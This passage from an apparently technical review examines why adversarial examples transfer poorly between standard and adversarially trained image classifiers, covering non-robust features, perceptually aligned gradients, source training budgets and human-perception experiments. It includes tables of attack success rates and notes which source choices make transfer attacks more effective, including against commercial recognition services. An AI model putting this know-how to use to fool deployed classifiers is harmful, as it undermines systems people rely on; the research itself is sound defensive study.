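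A classifier adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 0.1 would therefore withstand attacks of that size but share the standard classifier's weakness to larger ones. This may be why attacks generated on a standard classifier worked unusually well against Awad and colleagues' robust network, whose training budget was far smaller than the attack budget.

#### What the example leaves out

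The standard classifier in the example gives the strong feature no weight. The most accurate classifier for clean data would give it some, which would raise accuracy from 99.87% to 99.95%. An L-infinity attack built on that classifier would then move the strong feature by the full budget, because the sign of a gradient doesn't depend on its size. With a budget of 1.2, the attack would fool the robust classifier completely. The example's result for attacks from standard to robust classifiers at this budget therefore depends on the strong feature having zero weight. Images are less favourable to the attacker because strong and weak patterns overlap across the same colour values, and the attacker can move each value only one way.

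The example is also linear, so its gradients never change direction, whereas a network's gradient changes as the attack moves the image. The example's robust classifier is completely safe from attacks with a budget below 1, but real robust networks often fail under white-box attacks no larger than those they were trained on.

The example is least accurate for attacks from robust sources on standard targets. In the example, these attacks have no effect because the features are independent and the two classifiers share none of them. But perturbations from Awad and colleagues' robust source often fooled the standard network.

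### Features that standard networks use and robust ones largely ignore

The weak features in the example are non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that image classifiers learn such patterns alongside robust ones that people can see. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps it predict the label. In adversarial training, the perturbations keep reversing the non-robust features while the labels stay the same, so the network learns to give those features little weight.

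Reversing non-robust features is the easiest way to raise a standard network's loss, so attacks built on standard networks mostly do that. An adversarially trained target relies little on those features, so most of the perturbation has little effect on it. Djilani and colleagues describe the same idea in terms of blind spots. They argue that attacks on standard sources exploit blind spots that other standard networks share but that adversarial training removes.

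Tsipras and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained linear classifiers on MNIST. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. They also made a classifier robust without adversarial training by giving it only the better-correlated pixels. As they added more pixels, accuracy on clean images rose and robustness fell. This is good evidence that weakly predictive features make linear classifiers vulnerable, but features in a deep network are much harder to separate.

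Comparisons between transfer attacks offer less support. Djilani and colleagues class Admix as an attack on non-robust features and count its failure against robust networks as evidence for this explanation. But they link the momentum attack to gradient similarity, and the success rates of both attacks were roughly 30 times lower on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard one. The comparison gives no reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

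#### Entangled features

Springer and colleagues argue that robust and non-robust features are entangled. In their view, the small patterns that standard networks respond to are usually parts of larger patterns that robust networks use and people can recognise, rather than unrelated statistical quirks.

Entanglement between large and small patterns fits the asymmetry better than a clean division does. A perturbation that changes a large pattern also changes the small patterns inside it, so attacks from a robust source can fool a standard target. An attack on a standard source can easily alter the small patterns while leaving the large one mostly intact, so it has little effect on a robust target. Springer and colleagues' targeted attacks began to work on robust networks only when they made the source more robust, which is also consistent with entanglement.

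In the L2 formula, entanglement means that the cosine between a standard and a robust network's gradients is small but not zero. Only the standard target has a large enough gradient to make up for the small cosine. Awad and colleagues' results are only a partial test of this, because a training budget of 2/255 makes their source slightly robust. A source with a larger training budget might behave differently.

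The explanation based on non-robust features therefore holds in a weaker form. Robust networks rely less on these features than standard networks do, but an attacker cannot change them independently of the robust features.

### Does spatial frequency add another cause?

Standard networks might also rely more than robust ones on fine detail, which varies over a few pixels and so has a high spatial frequency. Attacks built on standard networks would then put much of the perturbation into detail that robust networks hardly respond to.

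The TI-FGSM attack, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2019 to evade defences, provides an indirect test. It blurs the source's gradient before each step, which removes fine detail from the perturbation. In Djilani and colleagues' experiments, TI-FGSM and DI-FGSM both used random resizing, so they differed mainly in the blur. The table compares their success rates when both use the same standard source.

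| Target and attack budget | DI-FGSM (no blur) | TI-FGSM (blur) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50, 4/255 | 71.3% | 43.6% |
| Standard ResNet-50, 16/255 | 94.6% | 83.5% |
| Robust ResNet-50, 4/255 | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Robust ResNet-50, 16/255 | 12.1% | 15.6% |

Blurring made the attack weaker against the standard network and slightly stronger against the robust one. Djilani and colleagues' results for other defences follow the same pattern, with one exception. Blurring raised the attack's success rate on all eight adversarially trained networks at budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. On the four largest, the rate at 16/255 rose from 4.3–5.2% to 6.8–7.5%. The exception was an ensemble of a robust and a standard network, where blurring made the attack slightly weaker at every budget.

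This suggests that fine detail contributes more to attacks on standard networks than to attacks on robust ones. Removing it does little to fix the mismatch, though, because the gains on robust targets are small. At 4/255, the blurred attack still fails on almost 98% of images.

The blur also makes a perturbation less sensitive to small shifts in position, so its effect on frequency may not be the only reason it helps. At 16/255, a smooth pattern could simply damage the picture more than a fine one. Testing blurred random noise of the same size would help rule that out.

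Even a large difference in frequency would be part of misalignment, not a third cause alongside flatness and misalignment. If two networks rely on different spatial frequencies or different parts of the picture, their gradients overlap less. The inner product in both formulas already includes this reduction, because it is the sum of the contributions from each frequency or, equally, from each image region. Measuring alignment separately for each frequency band and region would show where standard and robust networks disagree, which a single average cosine cannot show.

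## How well do strongly robust sources fool standard models?

Strongly robust sources fool standard models much less often than standard sources do, at least with small perturbations. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, replacing a standard source with a strongly robust one typically cuts the success rate on a standard ImageNet network by about two-thirds or more. Slightly robust sources can do better than standard ones. Awad and colleagues concluded that robust sources transfer better in general, but they tested only slightly robust ones and used much larger perturbations.

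### A matched comparison at 4/255

Djilani and colleagues ran nine transfer attacks from a standard WideResNet-101-2, then repeated them from an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. The target was always a standard ResNet-50. The success rate again counts every changed prediction.

They also tested BASES and TREMBA, the two attacks that combine several source networks with queries to the target. These comparisons are less well matched because the standard versions used ten and four networks, respectively, while the robust versions used the robust WideResNet and a robust Swin-B.

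| Attack | Standard source | Robust source |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.62% | 15.96% |
| DI-FGSM | 65.95% | 15.28% |
| TI-FGSM | 41.50% | 8.48% |
| VMI-FGSM | 61.22% | 16.47% |
| VNI-FGSM | 61.10% | 16.51% |
| Admix | 64.75% | 15.22% |
| UAP | 7.11% | 0.73% |
| Ghost | 49.36% | 17.95% |
| LGV | 87.39% | 81.34% |
| BASES (with queries) | 81.08% | 17.94% |
| TREMBA (with queries) | 89.56% | 67.54% |

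The standard source did better than the robust source with every attack. The gap in success rate averaged 35.19 percentage points across all eleven attacks and about 33.6 points across the nine that use a single source and no queries. For each of those nine except LGV, the robust source's success rate was between a tenth and just over a third of the standard source's.

Refinements that help attacks transfer between standard networks did little to improve transfer from the robust source. Admix beat the plain momentum attack, MI-FGSM, by 13 points with the standard source but did slightly worse than it with the robust source. A better attack algorithm therefore doesn't make up for an unsuitable source. The same was true when the source was standard and the target was robust.

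Strongly robust sources still fool standard targets more often than standard sources fool robust ones. With the momentum attack, adversarial examples from the robust WideResNet fooled the standard ResNet-50 on 15.96% of images, while those from the standard WideResNet fooled a robust ResNet-18 on only 0.98%. The two targets have different architectures, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of transfer direction, but it fits the earlier explanation based on the size of the target's gradient.

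### Why LGV is an exception

LGV lost only six points with the robust source, probably because the source was no longer robust when the attack began. Djilani and colleagues suggest that LGV's extra training at a high learning rate weakens the source's robustness. They were explaining why LGV gained little from a robust source when the target was also robust, but the same reasoning applies here.

In an appendix, ten LGV variants of the robust WideResNet all had a robust accuracy of 0% under AutoAttack. Ten variants made by the Ghost attack, which doesn't retrain the source, averaged 51.54%. LGV's 81.34% success rate is therefore little evidence of how well adversarial examples from a robust source transfer.

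The appendix confirms that LGV destroys the source's robustness, but it doesn't test whether this loss causes the high transfer rate. LGV also averages over many networks, which helps even when the source is standard. It beat Ghost by 38 points from the standard source and by 63 points from the robust one. The larger lead from the robust source is consistent with the loss of robustness improving transfer, but doesn't test it directly. A direct test would add adversarial examples to LGV's extra training to keep the variants robust, and check whether transfer to the standard network fell.

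TREMBA also did well with robust sources, but for a different reason. It trains a perturbation generator and leaves the source networks unchanged, so they stay robust. It also queries the target about 4,000 times per image, and this feedback probably makes up for much of the source's weakness.

### The gap across many networks

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) found the same ranking in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, a much larger study than the comparison above, which used only one pair of sources and one target. They tested nine attacks on 181 models, with attack budgets of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they chose the least robust, the median and the most robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard as defended sources.

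Undefended sources fooled undefended targets much better than defended sources did. On 68 undefended ImageNet networks, they reduced accuracy by an average of 25.05 points more than the most effective of the three defended sources. On 12 undefended CIFAR-10 networks, the difference was 49.20 points. Fenaux and colleagues also report that the defended source's degree of robustness mattered little.

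The defended networks use several kinds of defence, so this isn't a test of adversarial training alone. It does show that the gap in the matched comparison isn't limited to WideResNets. Including LGV among the nine attacks probably made the defended sources look better.

### How transfer changes with the source's training budget

To test intermediate levels of robustness as well, Springer and colleagues used ten ResNet-50 sources trained with L2 budgets of 0 (ordinary training), 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. They used the 300-step targeted attack described earlier, with a budget of 16/255.

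The table shows how often each target model predicted the attacker's chosen label. These attacks use the logit loss, which increases the network's raw score for that class.

| Standard target | Source budget 0 | Source budget 0.1 | Source budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
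| NASNet-Large | 60.3% | 81.6% | 58.3% |
| Average of eight convolutional networks | 43.2% | 72.6% | 57.4% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

For convolutional targets, success peaked at a training budget of about 0.1. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image, a perturbation of this size changes each colour value by less than a tenth of one step on the 0–255 scale. At a budget of 1, average success was 15 points lower than at 0.1. The source trained at that budget was already less effective than a standard one on DenseNet-121 and NASNet-Large, but still more effective on the other six convolutional networks.

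The decline continued at budgets of 3 and 5. Springer and colleagues plot the success rates without listing them, but they report that both targeted and untargeted transfer keep falling as robustness increases past the best point. A measure of how well perturbations carry over to the target's internal features also fell at these budgets. Slight robustness helped less in their CIFAR-10 experiments.

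The training budget at which a source transfers best depends on the target and the attack. On ViT and CLIP, a source budget of 1 was better than 0.1. For convolutional targets, the best budget also changed with the attack's loss function. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, average success on the eight convolutional networks rose from 12.8% at a budget of 0 to 53.5% at 0.1 and 61.2% at 1. With the other loss function, success peaked at a budget below 1.

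#### The same pattern in untargeted attacks

Most of the other evidence here concerns untargeted attacks, for which the best training budget could be different. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using sources trained at a range of L2 budgets. Averaged over three random seeds, success again rose with small training budgets and fell with large ones.

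They attribute this pattern to two opposing effects of adversarial training. As the training budget grows, the source becomes smoother, meaning its gradient changes less as the attack moves the image, which helps transfer. But its gradients also become less similar to those of standard networks, which hurts transfer. The gain from smoothness is larger than the loss from dissimilarity when the budget is small, and the reverse is true when it is large.

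Zhang and colleagues count a transfer only if both networks classify the clean image correctly and the perturbation then fools both. This rule lowers the rates for robust sources and may exaggerate the fall in transfer. But Springer and colleagues also found a fall when they looked only at the target's prediction, so the rule can't be the whole explanation.

### A study that found the opposite

Awad and colleagues reported in December 2025 that adversarially trained sources produce perturbations that transfer better, even to standard targets. They built a collection of 36 architectures, each in a standard and a robust version. Testing every pair would have taken too much computation, so they used small networks as sources and larger ones as targets.

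The sources were DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny, each in a standard and a robust version. The targets were eight larger networks, also in both versions. This gives 32 source–target pairs for each combination of standard and robust training. The test set was 2,000 ImageNet images, two from each class.

The attack was momentum integrated gradients, with a budget of 16/255. It averages the source's gradients over 20 copies of the current image, ranging from nearly black to full brightness, whereas most attacks use only the gradient at the current image. It then multiplies each averaged value by the corresponding colour value in the image and proceeds like the ordinary momentum attack.

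The claim that robust sources transfer better to standard networks is based on the smaller of two differences in the four-way comparison given earlier. Robust sources lowered the accuracy of standard targets by 6.3 points more than standard sources did, and the accuracy of robust targets by about 35 points more.

The size of that gap varied with the source's architecture. The next table averages the published results over the eight standard targets. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

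| Source architecture | Target accuracy, standard source | Target accuracy, robust source |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 28.5% | 23.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 22.8% | 19.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 40.0% | 28.2% |
| ViT-Tiny | 40.2% | 34.9% |

Adversarial training improved MobileNetV2 the most as a source, by about 12 points, and EfficientNet-B0 the least, by about 3. The standard EfficientNet-B0 was a more effective source than the robust versions of the other three networks, so an attacker's choice of architecture could matter more than whether the source was adversarially trained.

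Standard sources were better in five of the 32 pairs. Three of these matched a small network with a larger one from the same family: DenseNet-121 with DenseNet-201, EfficientNet-B0 with EfficientNet-B7, and ViT-Tiny with ViT-Base. A fourth paired EfficientNet-B0 with MobileNetV3, which reuses parts of EfficientNet's design. Awad and colleagues argue that closely related standard networks learn similar features, so even perturbations that depend on one network's details can transfer between them.

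### What could explain the conflict?

Counting the targets' errors on clean images can't explain why robust sources did better. Both kinds of source were tested on the same standard targets, so the gap is still 6.3 points if we measure the drop from clean accuracy instead.

Architecture could account for part of the conflict. The matched comparison by Djilani and colleagues used a WideResNet source and a ResNet target, which have similar architectures. In the opposing study, standard sources also did better when the source and target were similar. But Fenaux and colleagues found a gap of 25 points across 68 different ImageNet targets, so architectural similarity is unlikely to explain most of the conflict.

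#### Training budget

The most plausible explanation is that the two studies used sources with very different levels of robustness. Awad and colleagues trained their four robust sources at 2/255, and these kept only 7% to 14% accuracy under a white-box PGD attack at 4/255. Djilani and colleagues don't state the training budget of their robust WideResNet, but its Ghost variants kept about 52% accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger test, presumably run at the paper's usual budget of 4/255.

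A modest advantage over standard sources would also be unsurprising at a training budget of 2/255. By the rough conversions given earlier, this corresponds to an L2 budget of between 1.5 and 3. In the experiments by Springer and colleagues, sources trained with an L2 budget of 1 were past their peak on convolutional targets but still better than standard sources on most of them. This comparison involves two different norms and two types of attack, so it supports the explanation but does not establish it.

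#### Attack budget

The larger attack budget could also favour robust sources. At 4/255, attacks made with a strongly robust source's own gradients often fail against that source, and the resulting perturbation may be too weak to fool any model. At 16/255, attacks on a source trained at 2/255 almost always succeed. Perturbations of that size also disrupt standard networks even when they aren't tailored to each image. In the earlier tests on a standard ResNet-50, UAP's single fixed pattern changed 8.9% of predictions at 4/255 but 70.8% at 16/255.

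But attack budget alone probably doesn't explain the conflict. Springer and colleagues also attacked at 16/255, and transfer still fell as they increased the source's training budget. Their plots also include attack budgets of 8/255, 12/255 and 24/255, but none as small as the 4/255 used in the studies where standard sources transferred better.

#### Attack method and training recipe

Momentum integrated gradients may suit robust sources better than other attacks do. The choice of attack can change the size of the advantage of robust sources. In the targeted experiments, moving from a standard source to one with an L2 training budget of 1 raised average success on convolutional networks almost fivefold with the cross-entropy loss, but only by about a third with the logit loss. On the other hand, all eleven attacks in the matched comparison worked better with the standard source despite their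 very different designs, although momentum integrated gradients was not among them.

Training differences other than the use of adversarial examples could also matter. Awad and colleagues downloaded their standard networks from TensorFlow's model collection but trained the robust versions themselves, with no extra data augmentation for the convolutional networks. Zhang and colleagues found that three popular augmentation methods and label smoothing, which softens the training labels, all make a source's attacks transfer less well. If the downloaded networks were trained with any of these, part of their 6.3-point disadvantage may be unrelated to robustness. Awad and colleagues also trained the robust networks with free adversarial training, which may produce different sources from ordinary PGD training at the same budget.

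No study appears to change all these factors one at a time. The closest recent work, by Fenaux and colleagues, appeared at a conference in May 2026, but it used one attack budget for each dataset and compared existing networks without controlling their training budgets. Djilani and colleagues acknowledge concentrating on extremely robust models and call for experiments that vary both attack strength and source robustness.

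In one such experiment, researchers could train each of the four small architectures at several budgets, such as 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and keep the rest of the training unchanged. They could then attack the same standard targets at 4/255 and 16/255, using both momentum integrated gradients and a plain momentum attack. If the source's training budget is the main cause of the conflict, sources trained at 8/255 should do worse than standard ones at both attack budgets. If the attack budget is the main cause, they should do worse only at 4/255.

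## Why do strongly robust sources make meaningful perturbations that standard models resist?

Adversarial training removes most of a network's sensitivity to faint patterns that people can't see, so an attack on a strongly robust source has to change the picture in ways that people can see. Standard models probably resist these changes because meaningful changes take more perturbation than a small budget allows, and because they leave in place many of the faint patterns that a standard model uses to recognise the original class. The experiments in which robust sources changed what people saw used much larger budgets than 4/255, so people and standard models have not been tested at the same budget.

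### What robust gradients and perturbations look like

Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss at each pixel for standard and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animal classes into broad categories such as dog, bird and fish. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other features that a person would use to recognise the object. Researchers call gradients that follow such features perceptually aligned. Tsipras and colleagues only rescaled and clipped the values for display, so the difference did not come from the visualisation method.

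"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" reports the results of running PGD with budgets larger than most of those used in training. On a standard network, the result looked like a noisy copy of the original image. On a robust network, features of another class appeared, and people could often take the result for a picture of that class. This is also evidence against gradient masking in the robust network, because following a masked gradient would not lead to a convincing image of another class.

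The L2 budgets behind these pictures were far from the training budgets, especially for larger images.

| Dataset | Training budget (L2) | Budget for the pictures (L2) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 4 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 15 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1 | 40 | 40 |

Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that perturbations this large can change an image's true class. An L2 budget of 40, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image, changes each colour value by about 26 on the 0–255 scale. A perturbation at 4/255 changes each value by at most 4 and has an L2 norm of at most about 6. The pictures therefore show the result of following a robust network's gradients much further than a transfer attack at 4/255 can.

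In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019) repeatedly adjusted images to raise a robust classifier's score for a chosen class. Using one classifier per dataset, trained only for classification, they generated new images, filled in missing regions, sharpened low-resolution pictures and converted one kind of object into another. According to *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), the same procedure produces imperceptible, meaningless changes when used with a standard classifier.

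A network can have meaningful gradients without a large training budget. *MAGIC* (2022) edits images with a "quasi-robust" classifier, which has a low training budget and keeps high accuracy on clean images. The Restricted ImageNet network of Tsipras and colleagues had an L2 training budget of only 1. In the targeted experiments described earlier, a source with that budget fooled most standard networks more often than a standard source did. Meaningful gradients can therefore occur alongside good transfer, so they don't fully explain why transfer falls at larger training budgets.

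### Why adversarial training removes meaningless directions

As the example with 101 features showed, adversarial training makes a network give little weight to patterns that a permitted perturbation can reverse. Suppose a faint texture across the whole picture has a strength, measured in L2 distance, of +1 in images of one class and −1 in images of another. If training allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 3, the attack used in training can move the texture from +1 to −2, so the network learns to ignore it. The network can still use a pattern with a strength of 10, because the attack can only reduce it to 7.

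Adversarial training leaves only patterns that are too strong for the inner attack to reverse within the training budget. Strong patterns are more likely to be visible, which helps explain why the remaining gradients look meaningful. They also take a larger perturbation to reverse. An attacker could flip the faint texture with a perturbation slightly larger than 1, but would need one larger than 10 to flip the stronger pattern.

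Many directions in input space, such as a pattern of static that no photograph contains, carry no information about the class. Training images hardly vary in these directions, so ordinary training does little to control how the network responds to them. Adversarial training does control this, because its inner attack searches for any change that raises the loss, including unnatural ones.

Tsipras and colleagues argue more generally that a network with a low loss for every permitted perturbation must respond to all of them in nearly the same way. People are also largely insensitive to small pixel changes, so the robust network is closer to human vision in this respect than a standard network is.

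This argument explains why robust networks and people are insensitive to some of the same small changes, but not why they should respond similarly to larger ones. Two observers could both miss faint noise and still disagree about what makes an animal look like a dog. Tsipras and colleagues describe their gradient experiments as exploratory.

### Rival accounts of perceptually aligned gradients

A network can acquire aligned gradients without the inner attack of adversarial training. In 2019, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton asked whether aligned gradients are a general property of robust classifiers, and found them in classifiers that use randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Ross and Doshi-Velez had earlier trained classifiers with a penalty on large input gradients. This made the gradients easier for people to interpret, and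 targeted attacks on digits and letters produced images resembling the target class.

In 2022, Ganz, Kawar and Elad trained classifiers directly to have perceptually aligned gradients and found that the classifiers became significantly more robust. This suggests that aligned gradients can contribute to robustness as well as result from it, but it does not explain how robustness produces them.

In 2023, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju proposed a mechanism based on the data manifold, the thin set of natural-looking images within the space of all possible pixel values. Moving along the manifold might change an animal's shape or fur, while moving off it adds a pattern that no natural image would have. They argue that gradients become aligned when a network is more robust to moves off the manifold than along it. The network then remains sensitive mostly to natural changes. *MAGIC* cites an earlier,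 similar conjecture that adversarial training keeps gradients closer to the image manifold.

The accounts lead to different predictions about a network that is equally insensitive to input changes in every direction. If robustness alone produces perceptually aligned gradients, this network should have them. If the manifold account is right, it should not, because it is no more sensitive to natural changes than to unnatural ones. Srinivas and colleagues also describe excessive robustness, in which a network loses sensitivity to useful changes along the manifold and becomes less accurate.

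The manifold account could help explain weak transfer, because it allows two networks to agree about the visible content of an image and still have poorly aligned gradients. Suppose that the component along the manifold accounts for 4% of the squared length of a standard network's gradient. If a robust network's gradient lies entirely along the manifold, its cosine with the standard network's gradient is at most √0.04, or 0.2, even if the two networks agree perfectly about which natural changes matter. The 4% is an invented figure, and nobody can locate the manifold exactly.

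### Do these perturbations change what people see?

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether perturbations built on robust networks could change how people classify images. They used four ResNet-50s, one trained normally and three trained adversarially at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They built the perturbations without data from human subjects.

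Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose among nine animal categories. The attacks used budgets up to an L2 norm of 30. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random perturbations up to this size do not change how people classify images, and the perturbed images remain much closer to the originals than two natural photographs usually are to each other.

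Untargeted perturbations from the standard network had almost no effect on people. When the source was adversarially trained with a budget of 3, about 90% of human answers at an attack budget of 30 no longer matched the original category. The effect was about the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so it does not depend on a brief glimpse.

Targeted perturbations also worked. At a budget of 30, perturbations from the sources trained at 3 and 10 led people to choose the intended category about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. As a control, the researchers moved each image the same distance towards a real photograph of the target category. People's choices stayed at the baseline level, so blending in another picture by this amount isn't enough to change human judgements.

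The targeted effect also appeared with other starting images. The success rate was 51% for images of the same animals from a different source, 55% for pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% for random noise. The high rate for noise is weaker evidence than it seems, because the perturbed noise often looked unconvincing for some categories. People had to choose one of nine animals, so a faint resemblance could decide their answer.

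These results are strong evidence that robust gradients point towards changes that matter to people. They are much weaker evidence about perturbations at 4/255, because an L2 budget of 30 is about five times the largest possible L2 norm at that size. It also exceeds the largest possible norm at 16/255, about 24. The human results therefore don't conflict with the low success rates of strongly robust sources against standard networks at 4/255. A person might also see no new animal in those smaller perturbations.

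A comparison in the same experiment supports this. Gaziv and colleagues also tested the perturbations on a second robust network, trained the same way as the source but from different random initial weights. People typically needed about twice as much perturbation as this network before their answers changed at the same rate.

The source's training budget also affected how well perturbations worked on people, but the best budget was higher than for standard networks. Perturbations from the source trained at 1 were less effective than those from the source trained at 3, as were untargeted perturbations from the source trained at 10 for a given attack budget. In the targeted experiments by Springer and colleagues, the best training budget was about 0.1 for convolutional networks and higher for ViT and CLIP. These experiments used different tasks and attack budgets, but they suggest that no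 single level of source robustness is best for every observer.

### How much of the source's representation carries over?

A transferred attack can change the target model's prediction by altering many of the features the model uses or just a few vulnerable ones. Springer and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart by looking at the representation layer, the last layer before the class scores. Its values summarise the features the network has detected in the image.

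The researchers took 1,000 ImageNet images, each from a different class, and used 10 as goals and the other 990 as starting images. For each of the 9,900 pairs, they perturbed the starting image by up to 16/255 to bring its representation in the source network as close as possible to the goal image's. They then ran the perturbed image and the goal image through a standard target network and measured the cosine similarity between the two representations. A high value means that the change in the source's features also occurred in the target's.

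They repeated this for all ten of their ResNet-50 sources, so each source had its own 9,900 pairs. The table shows average similarity for some of the 12 targets, by the source's L2 training budget.

| Standard target | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.462 | 0.594 | 0.543 | 0.449 | 0.404 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.616 | 0.584 |
| NASNet-Large | 0.356 | 0.541 | 0.437 | 0.315 | 0.271 |
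| ResNet-50 V2 | 0.284 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.380 | 0.321 |
| Average of eight convolutional networks | 0.400 | 0.539 | 0.496 | 0.410 | 0.369 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.120 | 0.086 |
| CCT (a compact transformer) | 0.048 | 0.202 | 0.241 | 0.144 | 0.093 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.613 | 0.581 | 0.566 |

Similarity rose and then fell for every target. At a training budget of 5, it was still higher than with a standard source for ViT, CCT, CLIP, ResNet-50 V2 and the transformer LeViT. It was the same for VGG16, at 0.333, and lower for the remaining six targets, all convolutional. For convolutional targets, a training budget of 3 gave about the same average similarity as standard training.

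The similarity values are useful for comparing sources against one target, but not for comparing targets. CLIP had a similarity of 0.529 with the standard source, even though targeted attacks from that source almost never fooled it. Much of that similarity probably existed before the attack, because a network's representations of unrelated images can be fairly similar.

Springer and colleagues conclude that standard networks share only a few highly vulnerable features, which may be enough for an attack to transfer, while slightly robust networks share features with every target tested. They suggest that a strongly robust source does not use many of the non-robust features that standard targets use. An attack optimized against that source would then not target those features.

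The fall may have another cause. The test assumes that the attack gives the two images nearly the same representation in the source. This is harder with a more robust source, because the same pixel budget changes its representation less. The published similarities are for the target networks and don't show how closely the attack matched the representations in each source. If the match was worse in the sources trained at 3 and 5, similarity in the target would drop even if both networks used the same features.

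### Smoothness and gradient similarity

As described earlier, Zhang and colleagues explain the rise and fall as a trade-off in which adversarial training makes the source smoother but its gradients less similar to those of standard targets. They measure smoothness by σ, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. This eigenvalue is how quickly the gradient changes in the direction where it changes fastest, so a smaller σ means a smoother network. Smoothness matters because an attack takes many steps. If the source's gradient changes quickly, a direction that works on both networks near the original image may soon stop working on the target.

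Their argument for why adversarial training makes a network smoother starts from an image where the loss is at a local minimum. The gradient there is zero, so the largest rise in loss within an L2 budget ε depends on the curvature:

largest rise in loss ≈ ½ σ ε²

Adversarial training penalises this rise, and doubling the training budget quadruples the penalty on curvature. Real training images are rarely at an exact minimum, so the penalty also includes the size of the gradient. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, curvature dropped steeply at small training budgets and then levelled off. Gradient similarity with standard targets declined more gradually and kept declining at larger budgets.

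Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of gradient similarity to a shift in the training data. Adversarial training replaces natural images with perturbed ones, many of which lie off the data manifold, and a larger perturbation budget allows more of these. Two networks trained on different distributions should have less similar gradients than two trained on the same one. The manifold account of aligned gradients explains the decline more specifically. It implies that the robust source loses sensitivity to off-manifold directions in which standard networks still have large gradients.

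#### Evidence from other training methods

Comparing training methods that change smoothness and similarity in different ways can test this account. Zhang and colleagues compared several on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 source and a standard VGG16 target. The table shows their gradient similarity measurements and untargeted success rates at 4/255. Under the paper's strict rule, described earlier, a perturbation succeeds only if it fools both networks.

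| Source training | Gradient similarity | Smoother than standard? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | – | 42.3% |
| Label smoothing | 0.047 | Yes | 28.0–28.6% |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 0.139 | Yes | 55.6% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation plus a penalty on output gradients | 0.219 | Yes | 70.1% |

The input-gradient penalty made the source smoother and left similarity almost unchanged, and success rose by 13 points. Label smoothing also made the source smoother, but similarity fell by two-thirds and success dropped. The most successful method improved both smoothness and similarity. It combines sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, with a penalty on how fast the network's outputs change.

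Greater smoothness did not reliably improve transfer, so an attacker can't pick the best source by measuring smoothness alone. Sharpness-aware minimisation smooths a model less than an input-gradient penalty does, but it gave better transfer in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, the input-gradient penalty did better in 11 of 12.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how strongly gradient similarity and smoothness each correlated with attack success across all their sources. On CIFAR-10, when the attack budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the correlation for gradient similarity fell from 0.86–0.92 to 0.59–0.82, depending on the target, while the correlation for smoothness rose from 0.42–0.61 to 0.70–0.77. This makes sense because a larger budget takes the attack further from the original image, where a smooth source still gives useful directions. The shift was weaker on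 ImageNette.

#### Does this account predict the peak?

In regressions, smoothness and gradient similarity together explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in success, depending on the dataset, target and attack budget. But the researchers fitted the regressions to success rates they had already measured, and they included many training methods, not just adversarial training. A good overall fit therefore does not show that the regressions would predict the peak at the right training budget.

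The measured curves make a peak plausible, because the benefit of smoothness stops growing before the harm from reduced similarity does. However, many pairs of opposing effects would produce a peak somewhere. A stronger test would be to fit the regression only to sources without adversarial training, then use it to predict the success rate at each adversarial training budget.

The theoretical support is also only qualitative. Zhang and colleagues adapt a lower bound on the probability of transfer. The bound rises with the source's smoothness and with gradient similarity, S. If the constants have the sizes they assume, the bound is at most about 1 − √(2 − 2S), which is positive only when S exceeds about 0.5. The average similarity between the two standard networks in the table is 0.141, so the bound guarantees nothing for them, although the attack succeeds on 42.3% of images.

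If smoothness matters more at larger attack budgets, strongly robust sources should do better relative to standard ones at those budgets, and this prediction has some independent support. Zhang and colleagues attacked three commercial image-recognition services with perturbations from ResNet-50 sources trained on ImageNette. The table gives untargeted success rates at 8/255 and then at 16/255.

| Source's training budget (L2) | Amazon | Baidu | Alibaba |
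|---|---|---|---|
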